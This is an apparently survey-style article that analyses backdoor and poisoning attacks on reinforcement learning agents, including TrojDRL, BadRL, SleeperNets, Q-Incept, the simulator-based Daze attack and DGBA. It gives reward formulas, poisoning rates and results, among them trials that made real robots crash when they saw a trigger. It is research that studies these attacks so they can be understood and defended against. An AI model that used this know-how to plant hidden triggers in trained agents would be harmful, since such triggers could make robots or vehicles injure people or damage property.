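TrojDRL sets c to 1. The penalty matters as much as the bonus because the attack targets actor-critic algorithms, in which one network chooses actions and a second estimates the value of each state. The agent makes an action more likely only if it does better than the state's average. If every action earned +1 when the patch was present, the bonus would not lead the agent to favor any of them.

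*TrojDRL* covers two levels of access. A strong attacker runs the service to which a client has outsourced training, and can change observations, rewards and actions. This attacker forces the agent to take the target action on half of the triggered steps and some other action on the rest, so the agent receives both the bonus and the penalty. A weak attacker controls only the training environment. It can change observations and rewards but not actions, so it must wait for the agent to choose the target action.

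Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. They poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%. In Breakout, they also counted how many consecutive frames passed before the agent lost a life:

| Agent | Frames with trigger | Frames without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 723 | 613 |
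| Poisoned by the strong attacker | 24 | 660 |
| Poisoned by the weak attacker | 26 | 621 |
| Poisoned to act at random | 20 | 741 |

The standard deviations without the trigger were between 364 and 549 frames, so we can conclude little from the differences in the last column, but the trigger's effect is clear. The last row comes from an untargeted attack, in which the attacker replaces the agent's action with a random one and rewards it. This attack did as much damage as the targeted ones but needed more poisoned observations.

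Rathbun and colleagues later tested the weak version on a wider range of tasks. Its attack success rate was 99.8% in Breakout and 98.4% in Q\*bert, but only 57.2% in Highway Merge, a simple driving simulation. The high rates in the Atari games were partly due to the games themselves.

### Choosing the moment in BadRL

Regular intervals waste effort on moments when the agent's action hardly matters, such as the start of a game of Breakout. BadRL scores each targeted state by how much harm the target action would do there:

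attack value(s) = Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, a⁺)

Q\* contains the action values of the optimal policy π\*. If braking behind a lorry is worth 20 and accelerating is worth −80, the attack value is 100. On an empty road the same actions might be worth 19 and 20, so triggering the backdoor would achieve almost nothing. In both training and deployment, the attacker adds the trigger only when the attack value is among the highest encountered so far.

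To calculate these values, the attacker needs to practise beforehand in a simulator of the task. Cui and colleagues suggest that someone attacking a self-driving car could collect driving data in the same area. They call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know the agent's learning algorithm. However, the full version also overrides the agent's actions in training and adjusts the trigger so that the network learns it from fewer examples. Rathbun and colleagues point out that adjusting the trigger requires the gradients of the agent's policy network, which an outsider would not normally have.

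Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with TrojDRL on four Atari games. Each pair of figures below gives BadRL first:

| Game | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Benign return, as a share of normal | Return lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% / 99.4% | 100% / 98.7% | 100% / 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% / 26.8% | 100% / 94.9% | 84.9% / 3.1% |
| Q\*bert | 0.002% | 100% / 35.3% | 93.9% / 78.0% | 75.9% / 5.4% |
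| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% / 15.9% | 99.2% / 95.5% | 76.1% / 32.6% |

In Breakout, BadRL lowered the agent's score by 84.9% while adding the trigger to only 0.47% of frames in deployment, which supports the idea that a few well-chosen moments are enough. The comparison with TrojDRL is less informative about how well each method plants a backdoor, because it used poisoning rates about a tenth of the 0.025% in the original TrojDRL experiments. In the later tests, at a rate of 0.03%, even the weaker form of TrojDRL succeeded almost every time in Breakout.

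Selecting the most harmful moments also makes the target action harder to train. The agent loses the most reward by taking that action at these moments, so the false reward has to make up a larger difference. In Highway Merge, Rathbun and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 0.2% for a version of BadRL without the adjusted trigger. The most harmful moments were also so rare in that task that the attack poisoned few observations. Because this version lacked the adjusted trigger, the experiment tested BadRL's timing and rewards rather than the complete method.

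### Why a fixed bonus can fail

TrojDRL and BadRL use fixed rewards, which don't depend on what happens after the triggered step. Suppose a car observes a triggered image and can either stay in its lane or swerve. Neither action earns an immediate reward, but staying leads to a long drive that earns +1 at every later step, while swerving, the target action, ends the drive. With a discount factor of 0.9, the drive is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when it begins, so staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the triggered step.

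If the attacker adds c for swerving and subtracts c for staying, the values become

value of swerving = c

value of staying = −c + 9

The agent therefore learns to swerve only if c is greater than 4.5. With c = 1, swerving is worth 1 and staying is worth 8. If γ is 0.99, the future drive is worth 99 instead of 9, so c must exceed 49.5. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, for any fixed c, there is some task in which the agent will not learn the target action.

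With a bigger bonus, however, the agent may change its normal behaviour to collect it more often. Their second proof uses a task with a short route and a longer one, in which reaching the end earns c. The trigger appears at each intermediate state with probability β, the poisoning rate. The longer route has one more intermediate state, so it offers one more chance of a bonus but delays the final reward by a step. The agent prefers the longer route if γ > 1 − β, so when β is 1%, it does so if γ is above 0.99. The attacker can't prevent this by changing c, because c cancels out.

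The Car Racing experiments show both problems. With c = 5, the weak version of TrojDRL left the benign return at 96.2% of normal but had an attack success rate of only 18.1%. With c = 10, the success rate rose to 73.0%, but the benign return fell to 26.6%. Developers would probably not deploy a policy that drives that badly without a trigger.

### Rewards that depend on the return

SleeperNets solves this by subtracting the future from the agent's calculation. When the trigger is present, the attacker replaces the reward with

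R′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. V(s′) is the value of the next state. When the agent adds up its return, it adds γV(s′) back, and the two terms cancel:

| Rewards when the trigger is present | Value of swerving | Value of staying | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0 | 9 | Stay |
| Fixed, c = 1 | 1 | 8 | Stay |
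| Fixed, c = 5 | 5 | 4 | Swerve |
| Dependent on the return | 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 − 9 + 9 = 0 | Swerve |

The last row stays the same if γ rises to 0.99, because the future reward of 99 disappears in the same way. Swerving is worth 1 and staying is worth 0, regardless of the expected future reward.

The attacker also has to protect the agent's normal behaviour. In the example, the junction is worth 9 to an agent that stays in its lane, but only 1 when the trigger is present. Without a further correction, the agent would learn to avoid roads that lead to the junction. The attacker therefore changes the reward for the step before the trigger as well:

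R′ = R − γV(δ(s′)) + γV(s′)

This adds 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2, the amount the agent would otherwise expect to lose. The normal states keep the values they would have had without the attack.

Rathbun and colleagues use these two formulas to prove that a policy is optimal in the altered task exactly when it always takes the target action in triggered states and is optimal in the original task everywhere else. The guarantee holds only if training converges to an optimal policy. It also assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows V exactly. A neural network trained for a fixed number of steps may not reach an optimal policy, so the practical evidence comes from experiments.

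A real attacker has to estimate V, which is why SleeperNets needs outer-loop access. After an episode ends, the attacker randomly samples some of its steps, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each one, and uses the sums as estimates. The attacker changes only observations and rewards, and needs neither a simulator nor the ability to override actions.

The experiments covered six tasks and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. In Safety Car, a simulated robot moves towards a goal, and in Trade BTC the agent trades bitcoin. Each pair of figures gives the attack success rate first, followed by the benign return as a share of an unpoisoned agent's:

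| Task | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, weak version | BadRL, without adjusted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
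| Trade BTC | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |

These are averages over three training runs, with the better of the tested settings reported for each attack. The maximum poisoning rate was 0.5% in half of the tasks, ten times the 0.05% that Rathbun and colleagues emphasise. Actual poisoning rates could be much lower because the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the attack's success rate reached 100%. In Breakout, the poisoning rate fell to 0.001%.

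Another experiment tested how much the return-dependent term contributes to the attack's success. In Car Racing, with c at 10, the success rate rose from 22.3% without the term to 73.7% at half strength and 100% at full strength, as the theory predicts. In Breakout, Safety Car and Trade BTC, however, the success rate was about 100% even without the term. In Highway Merge, with c at 40, SleeperNets without the term reached 100%, while TrojDRL reached 57.2%. Some of the advantage must therefore come from another part of the attack, such as the correction to the preceding reward.

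A success rate of 100% also doesn't mean the agent fails completely. To measure the success rate, Rathbun and colleagues recorded a normal episode, added the trigger to every observation, and calculated how likely the agent was to choose the target action. They did not measure what would have happened next. In Trade BTC, the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price of bitcoin, but the agent could reverse the bet the next day.

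### Bounded rewards and altered actions

SleeperNets can require rewards far outside the normal range. In Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards ranging from −5 to +6. Many training programs routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attacker's influence. If the car's rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the −9 for staying becomes 0. Swerving is then worth 1 and staying is worth 9, so the backdoor fails.

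Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, respond with Q-Incept, an attack that keeps every reward within the normal range. They first show that forcing the agent to swerve more often, as the strong version of TrojDRL does, would not help, because the agent would still learn from the extra swerves that swerving ends the drive.

Q-Incept instead changes the record of what the agent did. After an episode, the attacker looks for steps at which the agent chose a good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The car stayed in its lane and completed a long drive, but its record now shows that it observed the trigger, swerved and then completed the drive. In the theoretical version, the following rule determines which action's outcome goes into the record:

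φ(δ(s), a) = the action with the highest Q(s, ·) if a = a⁺, and a otherwise

The attacker also raises the reward for the target action as far as the range allows and lowers it for other actions. With rewards between 0 and 1, swerving appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, and staying is worth 0 + 9 = 9. The difference is 1 for any γ. Q-Incept misleads the agent about the consequences of the target action, whereas SleeperNets makes the agent indifferent to them.

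Like SleeperNets, the method comes with a proof that the best policy in the altered task takes the target action in triggered states and remains optimal elsewhere. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true action values. In practice, the attacker estimates them by training a separate Q-network on the agent's unaltered experience. Where the agent chose badly, the attacker can leave the action unchanged and add only the trigger and a low reward, so that ignoring the trigger looks like a mistake.

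The experiments added three tasks: Frogger, Pacman and CAGE-2, a simulation in which the agent defends a computer network. All the attacks had to keep rewards within the range observed so far, and TrojDRL could override actions. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | Benign return, in the same order |
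|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% | 18,381 / 16,840 / 17,617 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% | 392 / 367 / 366 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 583 / 666 / 671 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 461 / 443 / 455 |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% | −45.5 / −50.2 / −53.1 |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 14.9 / 15.1 / 15.1 |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% | 12.0 / 9.2 / 10.9 |

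SleeperNets reached a 100% success rate in Q\*bert with a maximum poisoning rate of 0.03%, but only 55.6% at ten times that rate when rewards were bounded. Its guarantee depends on rewards that ordinary clipping would remove, a weakness Q-Incept does not have. Altering the recorded actions was essential to Q-Incept, at least in CAGE-2, where its success rate dropped below 5% when Rathbun and colleagues left those actions unchanged.

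The results are weaker in Highway Merge. A rate of 10%, which is 20 times the maximum in the SleeperNets experiments, produced a success rate of only 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points. Training there lasts only 100,000 steps, which gives the attacker's Q-network little time to learn. Starting with a fully trained Q-network raised the success rate to 93.4%, but this requires earlier access to the task.

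A separate test of Q-Incept used a deep Q-network in Q\*bert. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the attack success rate was 92.6% and the benign return was 14,092, compared with 13,724 for an unpoisoned agent. Q-Incept therefore does not depend on PPO, although this test covered only one game.

### An opponent's moves as the trigger

A patch on the screen requires someone to edit the image or put an object in front of a camera. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) argue in *BACKDOORL* that earlier backdoors were limited to simple systems such as Atari games because the attacker had to modify observations freely. They instead use another agent's behaviour as the trigger.

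In a two-player contest, each agent's actions can influence what the other observes, as *PolicyCleanse* (2023) explains. In BackdooRL, the attacker chooses particular actions by the opponent as the trigger. When the victim observes them, it switches from its normal policy to one that makes it lose quickly. For example, a robot that wrestles competently might collapse after its opponent moves one arm in an unusual way.

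In deployment, the attacker needs to control only the opponent, with no access to the victim's sensors or computer. Planting the backdoor requires much more access. According to Rathbun and colleagues, BackdooRL assumes total control over training and uses imitation learning to make the agent copy a fixed losing policy when it observes the trigger. This policy serves as the target action. Because the agent copies it instead of learning it from rewards, BackdooRL doesn't have to make the target behaviour look rewarding, which is the problem SleeperNets and Q-Incept were designed to solve.

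Other researchers have used triggers that unfold over time. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2022) hides the trigger in a sequence of observations, so no single frame contains all of it, according to Cui and colleagues. Rathbun and colleagues describe an earlier attack on networks with memory, from *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang et al., 2019), that keeps working after the trigger disappears. If a car were controlled by such a network, removing the trigger object from the road might not restore its normal behavior.

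### Poisoning a stored dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded observations, actions and rewards, without acting in the environment. An attacker who can edit this dataset before training doesn't need to break into the training computer.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Mind Your Data!*. Cui and colleagues say the attacker in this paper can flip the rewards for consecutive steps or for steps sampled evenly from the data. They argue that changing consecutive steps can shift the policy severely and make the attack easier to notice.

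An offline agent is in one respect an easier target than an agent that trains by trial and error. If the dataset falsely records that a swerve led to a long and successful drive, the agent can't swerve during training to find out what really happens. The behavioural cloning policies that Kalra and colleagues poisoned had the same weakness, although an offline agent also learns from rewards.

The rewards in SleeperNets depend on the value of the agent's current policy, so the attacker has to adjust them as the policy changes during training. Rathbun and colleagues noticed a related problem when they used Q-Incept against a deep Q-network, which stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. Records altered early might become less effective as the agent improved, so the attacker altered each one only when the agent drew it from storage. Someone who supplies a dataset and then loses access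 to it can't make such adjustments.

### What sensor access alone would achieve

Most of these attacks change rewards or actions as well as observations, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve through the sensors alone. The requirements for planting each backdoor are as follows:

| Attack | Changes rewards | Changes actions | Further access |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | Yes | In the strong version | The training service or the training environment |
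| BadRL | Yes | In the full version | A simulator, and the network's gradients to adjust the trigger |
| SleeperNets | Yes | No | The full record of each episode before the agent learns from it |
| Q-Incept | Yes, within the normal range | Yes, in the record only | The same, plus a separately trained Q-network |
| BackdooRL | Yes | Yes | Full control of training |

The changes to rewards matter. If an attacker adds a patch to random images but leaves the rewards and actions alone, a table-based agent learns the same action with the patch as without it, as with cheap-talk messages, so no backdoor forms.

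An attacker with access only to the sensors would have to choose more carefully when to show the patch. They could show it only when accelerating was the right action, as Kalra and colleagues did in their driving dataset. A neural network might then associate the patch with accelerating, and accelerate even behind a lorry. TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept don't test this possibility, because the attacker changed the rewards in all of them. Daze, an attack that works through the simulator, is more relevant to how a backdoor could reach a real robot.

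Activating a backdoor requires less access than planting one, but how much depends on the trigger. In the original Safety Car experiments, the trigger was a lidar reading that showed four obstacles around the robot in a task that contains only one. An attacker who could spoof lidar might be able to produce it. In Trade BTC, the trigger was an extra input, set to 1 when the attack was active and 0 otherwise. No market movement or faulty sensor would produce that input, so the attacker would also need access to the deployed software.

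## Can the attack come through a simulator or work on a real robot?

Most attackers who plant a backdoor first have to break into the training computer. A malicious simulator could give them much of the same control without a break-in, because developers install simulators themselves. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that an attacker could use such a simulator to plant a backdoor without changing or even reading the agent's rewards. They also tried the poisoned policies on real robots.

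### What a simulator controls

Engineers train many robot policies in simulation because trials on real hardware are expensive and can be dangerous. At each step, the training program sends an action to the simulator, which calculates and returns the new state. Popular robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet do only this, and the engineers' own code calculates the reward.

A simulator's author can falsify observations and transitions throughout training, but often can't access the rewards. TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept would fail in that case because they all need reward access. The author also has to complete the attack before knowing who will use the simulator or for what task. During training, the simulator has only inner-loop access.

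### How Daze works

Rathbun and colleagues call their attack Daze. It uses the fact that acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task worth training an agent for. For any state s and policy π,

max Q^π(s, a) ≥ average of Q^π(s, a′) over all actions a′

because the largest of a set of numbers is never below their average. An attacker can therefore punish an agent by making it act at random, even without knowing what the task is or how it is scored.

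During training, the simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator continues as if the trigger had never appeared. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and executes random actions instead. During these steps the agent is "dazed", and the simulator adds a second mark, such as noise, to its observations. Without that mark, the agent would associate the results of the random actions with ordinary observations.

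In the earlier example of the car, staying in its lane leads to a drive worth 9, and swerving, the target action, ends it. With Daze, the values when the trigger is present become:

| Action the agent chooses | What the simulator does | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Lets the car continue as if the agent had seen no trigger | 9 |
| Stay | Executes a random action, then more of them | At most 4.5 |

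The second value is at most 4.5 because a random choice between two actions ends the drive half the time. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the values become 99 and at most 49.5, so swerving is still better. Unlike SleeperNets, Daze doesn't have to estimate future rewards, because the punishment is the loss of the agent's future reward and so grows as that reward grows.

In practice, the simulator can't determine what the agent would have done without the trigger, so it returns the same state with the trigger removed and the agent chooses again. The extra step reduces the value of swerving from 9 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

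That small loss helps explain why a single random action might not be enough. If the car had ten possible actions and only one ended the drive, a random choice would keep nine tenths of the value, which is also 8.1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the target action. Several random actions in a row make the loss larger. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack success rate was 40.3% with the shortest runs of random actions and 92.4% with the length used in the main experiments.

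When the trigger is present, the simulator never carries out the swerve, so the agent never experiences the consequences. In deployment, nothing intercepts the action, so the car swerves.

Daze therefore combines a sensing attack with an actuator attack. The trigger falsifies the observation, but the agent learns to respond to it only because the simulator also changes which actions take effect. The simulated physics and the rewards for what actually happens remain accurate, but the agent credits those rewards to actions that the simulator did not execute. An attacker who could only point a laser at a camera during training could not change which actions take effect.

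### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state, it does better than choosing the next action at random:

V^π(s) > average of Q^π(s, a′) over all actions a′

They assume that for every policy that fails this test, some reasonable policy has a higher value in every state. In other words, random action is never part of an optimal policy. They also assume that observations with the trigger never occur in the original task. Under these assumptions, they prove two theorems about any policy π\* that is optimal in the altered task:

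1. π\* always takes the target action when the trigger is present.
2. π\* is also optimal in the original task whenever the trigger is absent.

The second theorem follows almost directly from the first. An agent that always obeys the trigger is never dazed, so it experiences the altered task the same way it would experience the original.

Rathbun and colleagues describe their assumption as fairly weak, but taken literally it excludes any task with even one state where all actions are equally good, such as a fork between two equally long roads. They reply that the attack should still work if the agent is likely to reach a later state where acting randomly lowers its return. This is plausible, and their experiments support it, since they tested Daze on tasks without checking that the assumption held. Like the guarantees for SleeperNets and Q-Incept, the theorems cover only optimal policies.

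### Results in simulation

The main experiments used PPO. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged figure has to run. Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher have continuous actions, so an action counted as a success if every component was within 0.2 of the target. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Task | Poisoning rate | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Benign return with Daze | Return of unpoisoned agent |
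|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 1% | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper | 1% | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 1% | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100% | 479.8 | 380.4 |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 591.8 | 628.7 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 465.6 | 476.5 |

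In the four Atari games, Daze did about as well as attacks that control the rewards. Q-Incept's success rates there were between 99.2% and 100%. The differences in benign return were mostly small compared with the variation between runs, but in Half Cheetah the return fell by about 6%, slightly more than one standard deviation.

The large lead in the first three tasks is harder to interpret. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for a short list of actions, such as left or right, so Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous actions. They acknowledge that a better adaptation may be needed. In these three tasks, the trigger was an extra input that switched on and off, which no physical object could produce.

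The poisoning rate leaves out the dazed steps. In Half Cheetah, these made up another 2% of training, so the simulator interfered with about 3% of steps in total. In the Atari games, they added at most 0.23%. Their share generally falls as training continues, because an agent that has learned to obey the trigger is no longer punished.

Daze also worked with other learning algorithms. With TD3, a method for continuous actions that learns from stored experience, the attack's success rate was at least 99.5% in all three continuous tasks. The unpoisoned return listed for Hopper in that test matches the PPO figure exactly, including the standard deviation. It may be a copying error, so it is weak evidence of the attack's effect on normal behaviour. Against a deep Q-network at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the success rate was 96.5% in Q\*bert but only 74.1% in Breakout.

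### Changing the simulated world

Someone who writes a simulator could also change the simulated world's dynamics, which Daze leaves unchanged. Making a surface more slippery, for instance, would be environment poisoning. The agent learns a policy that suits the altered world, and the policy does harm when developers use it in the real one, as with the car that trained on an inverted sensor. The attack uses no trigger, so the agent always follows the attacker's policy.

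Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how an attacker could make a chosen policy π† the best one to learn by altering rewards, transition probabilities or both. Their condition for success is

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

where ρ is a policy's average reward in the altered environment and ε is a safety margin. A task with ten states and three actions has 59,048 other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker has to check only the 20 that differ from π† in a single state.

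The attacker can make an unwanted action less attractive by lowering its reward or by making it lead to worse states more often. If the attacker shifts probability p from a state worth V₁ to one worth V₂, the action's value falls by γp(V₁ − V₂), where γ is the discount factor. Suppose overtaking normally leads to a state worth 10, but a slippery road makes 20% of attempts end in a state worth −10. With γ = 0.9, the value of overtaking falls by 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.6. An attacker with access to the rewards could instead subtract 3.6 directly from the reward for overtaking.

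Changing the transitions alone doesn't always work. If an unwanted action earns a large immediate reward, worse consequences later may not outweigh it. When the attack does work, the attacker can leave the results of the target policy's actions unaltered and change only the results of other actions, as Rakhsha and colleagues show. As the agent learns to avoid those other actions, the attacker has less to falsify.

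Their attacker does not need to know the agent's learning algorithm but must know the true rewards and transition probabilities. Someone who writes a general-purpose simulator would know the transitions but not the rewards. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attack on the environment can transfer between learners, although it still required full knowledge of the environment.

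*Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) removed that requirement too. Its attacker can adjust settings such as terrain height or wind strength without knowing how they affect the task. The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent that observes the victim's behaviour, compresses it into a short numerical summary, and learns which adjustments bring it closer to recordings of the desired behaviour.

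In a simulated landscape, the attacker changed the terrain so that a table-based agent learned to walk around the edge instead of taking the best route. Agents using Q-learning fully adopted the new route within 500 episodes. By then, the attacker had altered between 40% and 54% of the terrain settings by Xu and colleagues' measure, a conspicuous change. Learning the attack also took about 23 hours of computing time.

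In LunarLander, the attacker used wind to teach a spacecraft to hover beside the landing pad instead of landing on it. A deep Q-network learned to hover within two rounds of interference and a PPO agent within three, with 80 training episodes between rounds. Both agents still followed the attacker's flight path in the natural environment, without the attacker's wind. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the attacker's own network rated the agent's flight path at least 90% similar to the attacker's, which is a less direct test than counting failed landings.

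All of this evidence comes from simulated tasks. Few attackers could reshape a landscape or control the wind while a real robot trained, but the author of a simulator could do either just by changing some numbers.

### Two robots with a Daze backdoor

Rathbun and colleagues built two tasks to test whether a backdoor planted by Daze would still work after the move from simulation to hardware. In Intersection, a small wheeled Turtlebot must wait for another Turtlebot to clear a crossing before driving across. In Waiter, a larger Fetch robot must carry a ball on a plate to a table 3 metres away. The policies for both tasks used images from a depth camera, which records how far away things are.

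The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam the researchers hung from the ceiling in front of the robot. The trigger had to be a solid object because a depth camera barely registers a flat printed pattern. During training, the simulator varied the shape's size and position slightly so that the policy would also recognise the real foam shape.

When the foam trigger was in view, the Turtlebot drove into the other robot. In one run it began to stop, as it should have, then accelerated when the foam appeared. The Fetch robot turned sharply left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Without the foam, both robots completed their tasks. Rathbun and colleagues believe this is the first demonstration of a reinforcement learning backdoor causing harmful behaviour in physical robots.

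The success rates for these tasks, 92.3% for Intersection and 93.2% for Waiter, were measured in simulation, although they appear under the heading of real-world environments. The benign returns, which were 5% and 11% below those of unpoisoned agents, also come from simulation. The hardware evidence consists of videos and of speed and turning records from two runs of each task. This is enough to show that the backdoor can work on a robot, but not to estimate how often it does.

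### When the attacker controls only the camera

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, did measure success rates on a physical robot, a TurtleBot3 that navigates around obstacles indoors. Its policy combines a camera image x_t with a set of 36 lidar distances s_t. An attacker can put a printed patch on the floor, which changes the image but leaves the lidar readings as they were:

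normal observation: (x_t, s_t)

observation with the patch: (x̃_t, s_t)

The network therefore receives the same patch with different distances each time. Suppose the patch adds 3 points to the network's score for turning left, and a wall on the left subtracts 5. The robot would turn left in an open room but not beside the wall. An attacker who controls the whole observation, as in most Atari experiments, doesn't have this problem.

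Huang and colleagues argue that this makes a single fixed trigger unreliable. Their method, DGBA, trains the policy to respond to a family of patches produced by a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in stages. The method also varies the patches' size and lighting, and adds them only at the steps where the agent's action most affects what it learns. For the real trials, the researchers printed a patch from this family and placed it on the robot's route.

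They trained all the policies in a simulator and tested them on the robot, using PPO and TRPO, an older relative of PPO. The attacker poisoned 5% of training steps in every case:

| Attack | PPO: reached the goal, no patch | PPO: attack success | TRPO: reached the goal, no patch | TRPO: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
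| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

DGBA's success rate on PPO was 83.5%. It fell to 43.4% with a single fixed patch instead of the generated family, to 56.7% without the variations in size and lighting, and to 51.6% when the attacker chose the training steps at random.

These results show that earlier attacks can do much worse on a robot than in a video game, but they don't establish that the lidar is the reason. Training with many patches could simply help the policy recognise a patch from new angles and in different light. Huang and colleagues state that their method reduces the variation caused by the lidar readings, but they don't prove it, and they didn't test the attacks on a robot with only a camera. The robot's continuous actions could also be a reason, since SleeperNets did badly with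 continuous actions in Half Cheetah, Hopper and Reacher, even though the attacker controlled the trigger completely.

DGBA also needs more access than its threat model suggests. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can't change the rewards and only adds patches to a small share of the training data. But their procedure adds a training step that directly adjusts the policy's weights until the policy produces the target command when a patch is present, and an attacker would need control of the training program to do this. This step also means that DGBA doesn't have to make the target action seem rewarding, as TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets do, so the comparison with them favours DGBA.

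### How far the robot trials generalise

Neither group reports enough runs to estimate how reliable a physical attack would be. Huang and colleagues give percentages but not the number of trials. With 100 trials per attack, the uncertainty in the 83.5% would be about 7 percentage points either way, and DGBA's lead over BadRL would be clear. With 20, the uncertainty would be about 16 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

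Neither study includes a control showing how often an unpoisoned robot performs the target action when it encounters the foam or the patch. The targets included driving forward, turning and stopping, which robots also do in normal operation, so some of the successes on the TurtleBot3 might be ordinary driving. The collisions in the Daze videos are hard to explain that way.

The test settings were simple and closely matched the training. Rathbun and colleagues made the simulated and real rooms almost the same size and surrounded both with flat walls to keep background objects from interfering. The TurtleBot3 drove among stationary obstacles at no more than 0.22 metres per second, well below walking pace. A busy street would give the policy far more varied images, which could make the trigger harder to recognise but would also make the normal task harder. The trials therefore don't show whether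 a backdoor is more fragile than the rest of what a policy learns.

The triggers were visible: the patch covered about 4% of the TurtleBot3's camera image, and the foam cross could be seen by anyone in the room. Being visible may not protect a robot in practice, because a bystander would have no reason to connect an odd piece of foam with a collision. But someone still has to put the object in the right place at the right time, and the author of a simulator may be far from the robots trained in it.

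An attacker who publishes a general-purpose simulator would also have to guess which target action would do harm. Daze can teach an action without any knowledge of the task, but in both robot experiments the researchers knew the task and picked an action that would make the robot crash. An attacker who supplies a simulator for a particular robot or warehouse could choose an action the same way, so that case is closer to what the experiments tested.

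Rathbun and colleagues cite no real case of a malicious simulator, or of anyone triggering a backdoor in a working robot. They warn about the attack because developers trust outside simulators and may find the interference hard to notice, since engineers often add random disturbances to simulators on purpose. For now, they advise using simulators whose code developers can inspect.

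## Why can an honest test miss a dangerous policy?

Developers usually test whether a policy is safe by running it many times and counting the failures. If the sensors are accurate during these runs and nobody has tampered with the scores, the count is correct, but it covers only the situations that came up. Attackers judge a backdoor's stealth by benign return, the total reward the policy earns without the trigger, so they have already made sure that the policy does well in those runs.

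### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of episodes and the episodes are independent. The probability that it completes N episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that developers can't rule out with 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for side effects in small medical trials. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so Np is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. Rounding this up gives the rule of three:

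upper bound on p ≈ 3/N

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. For 30 patients, the full formula gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the complication rate, and the rule gives 10%. For a robot that completes 3,000 episodes without a crash, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the crash rate. A robot that crashes more often than that would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

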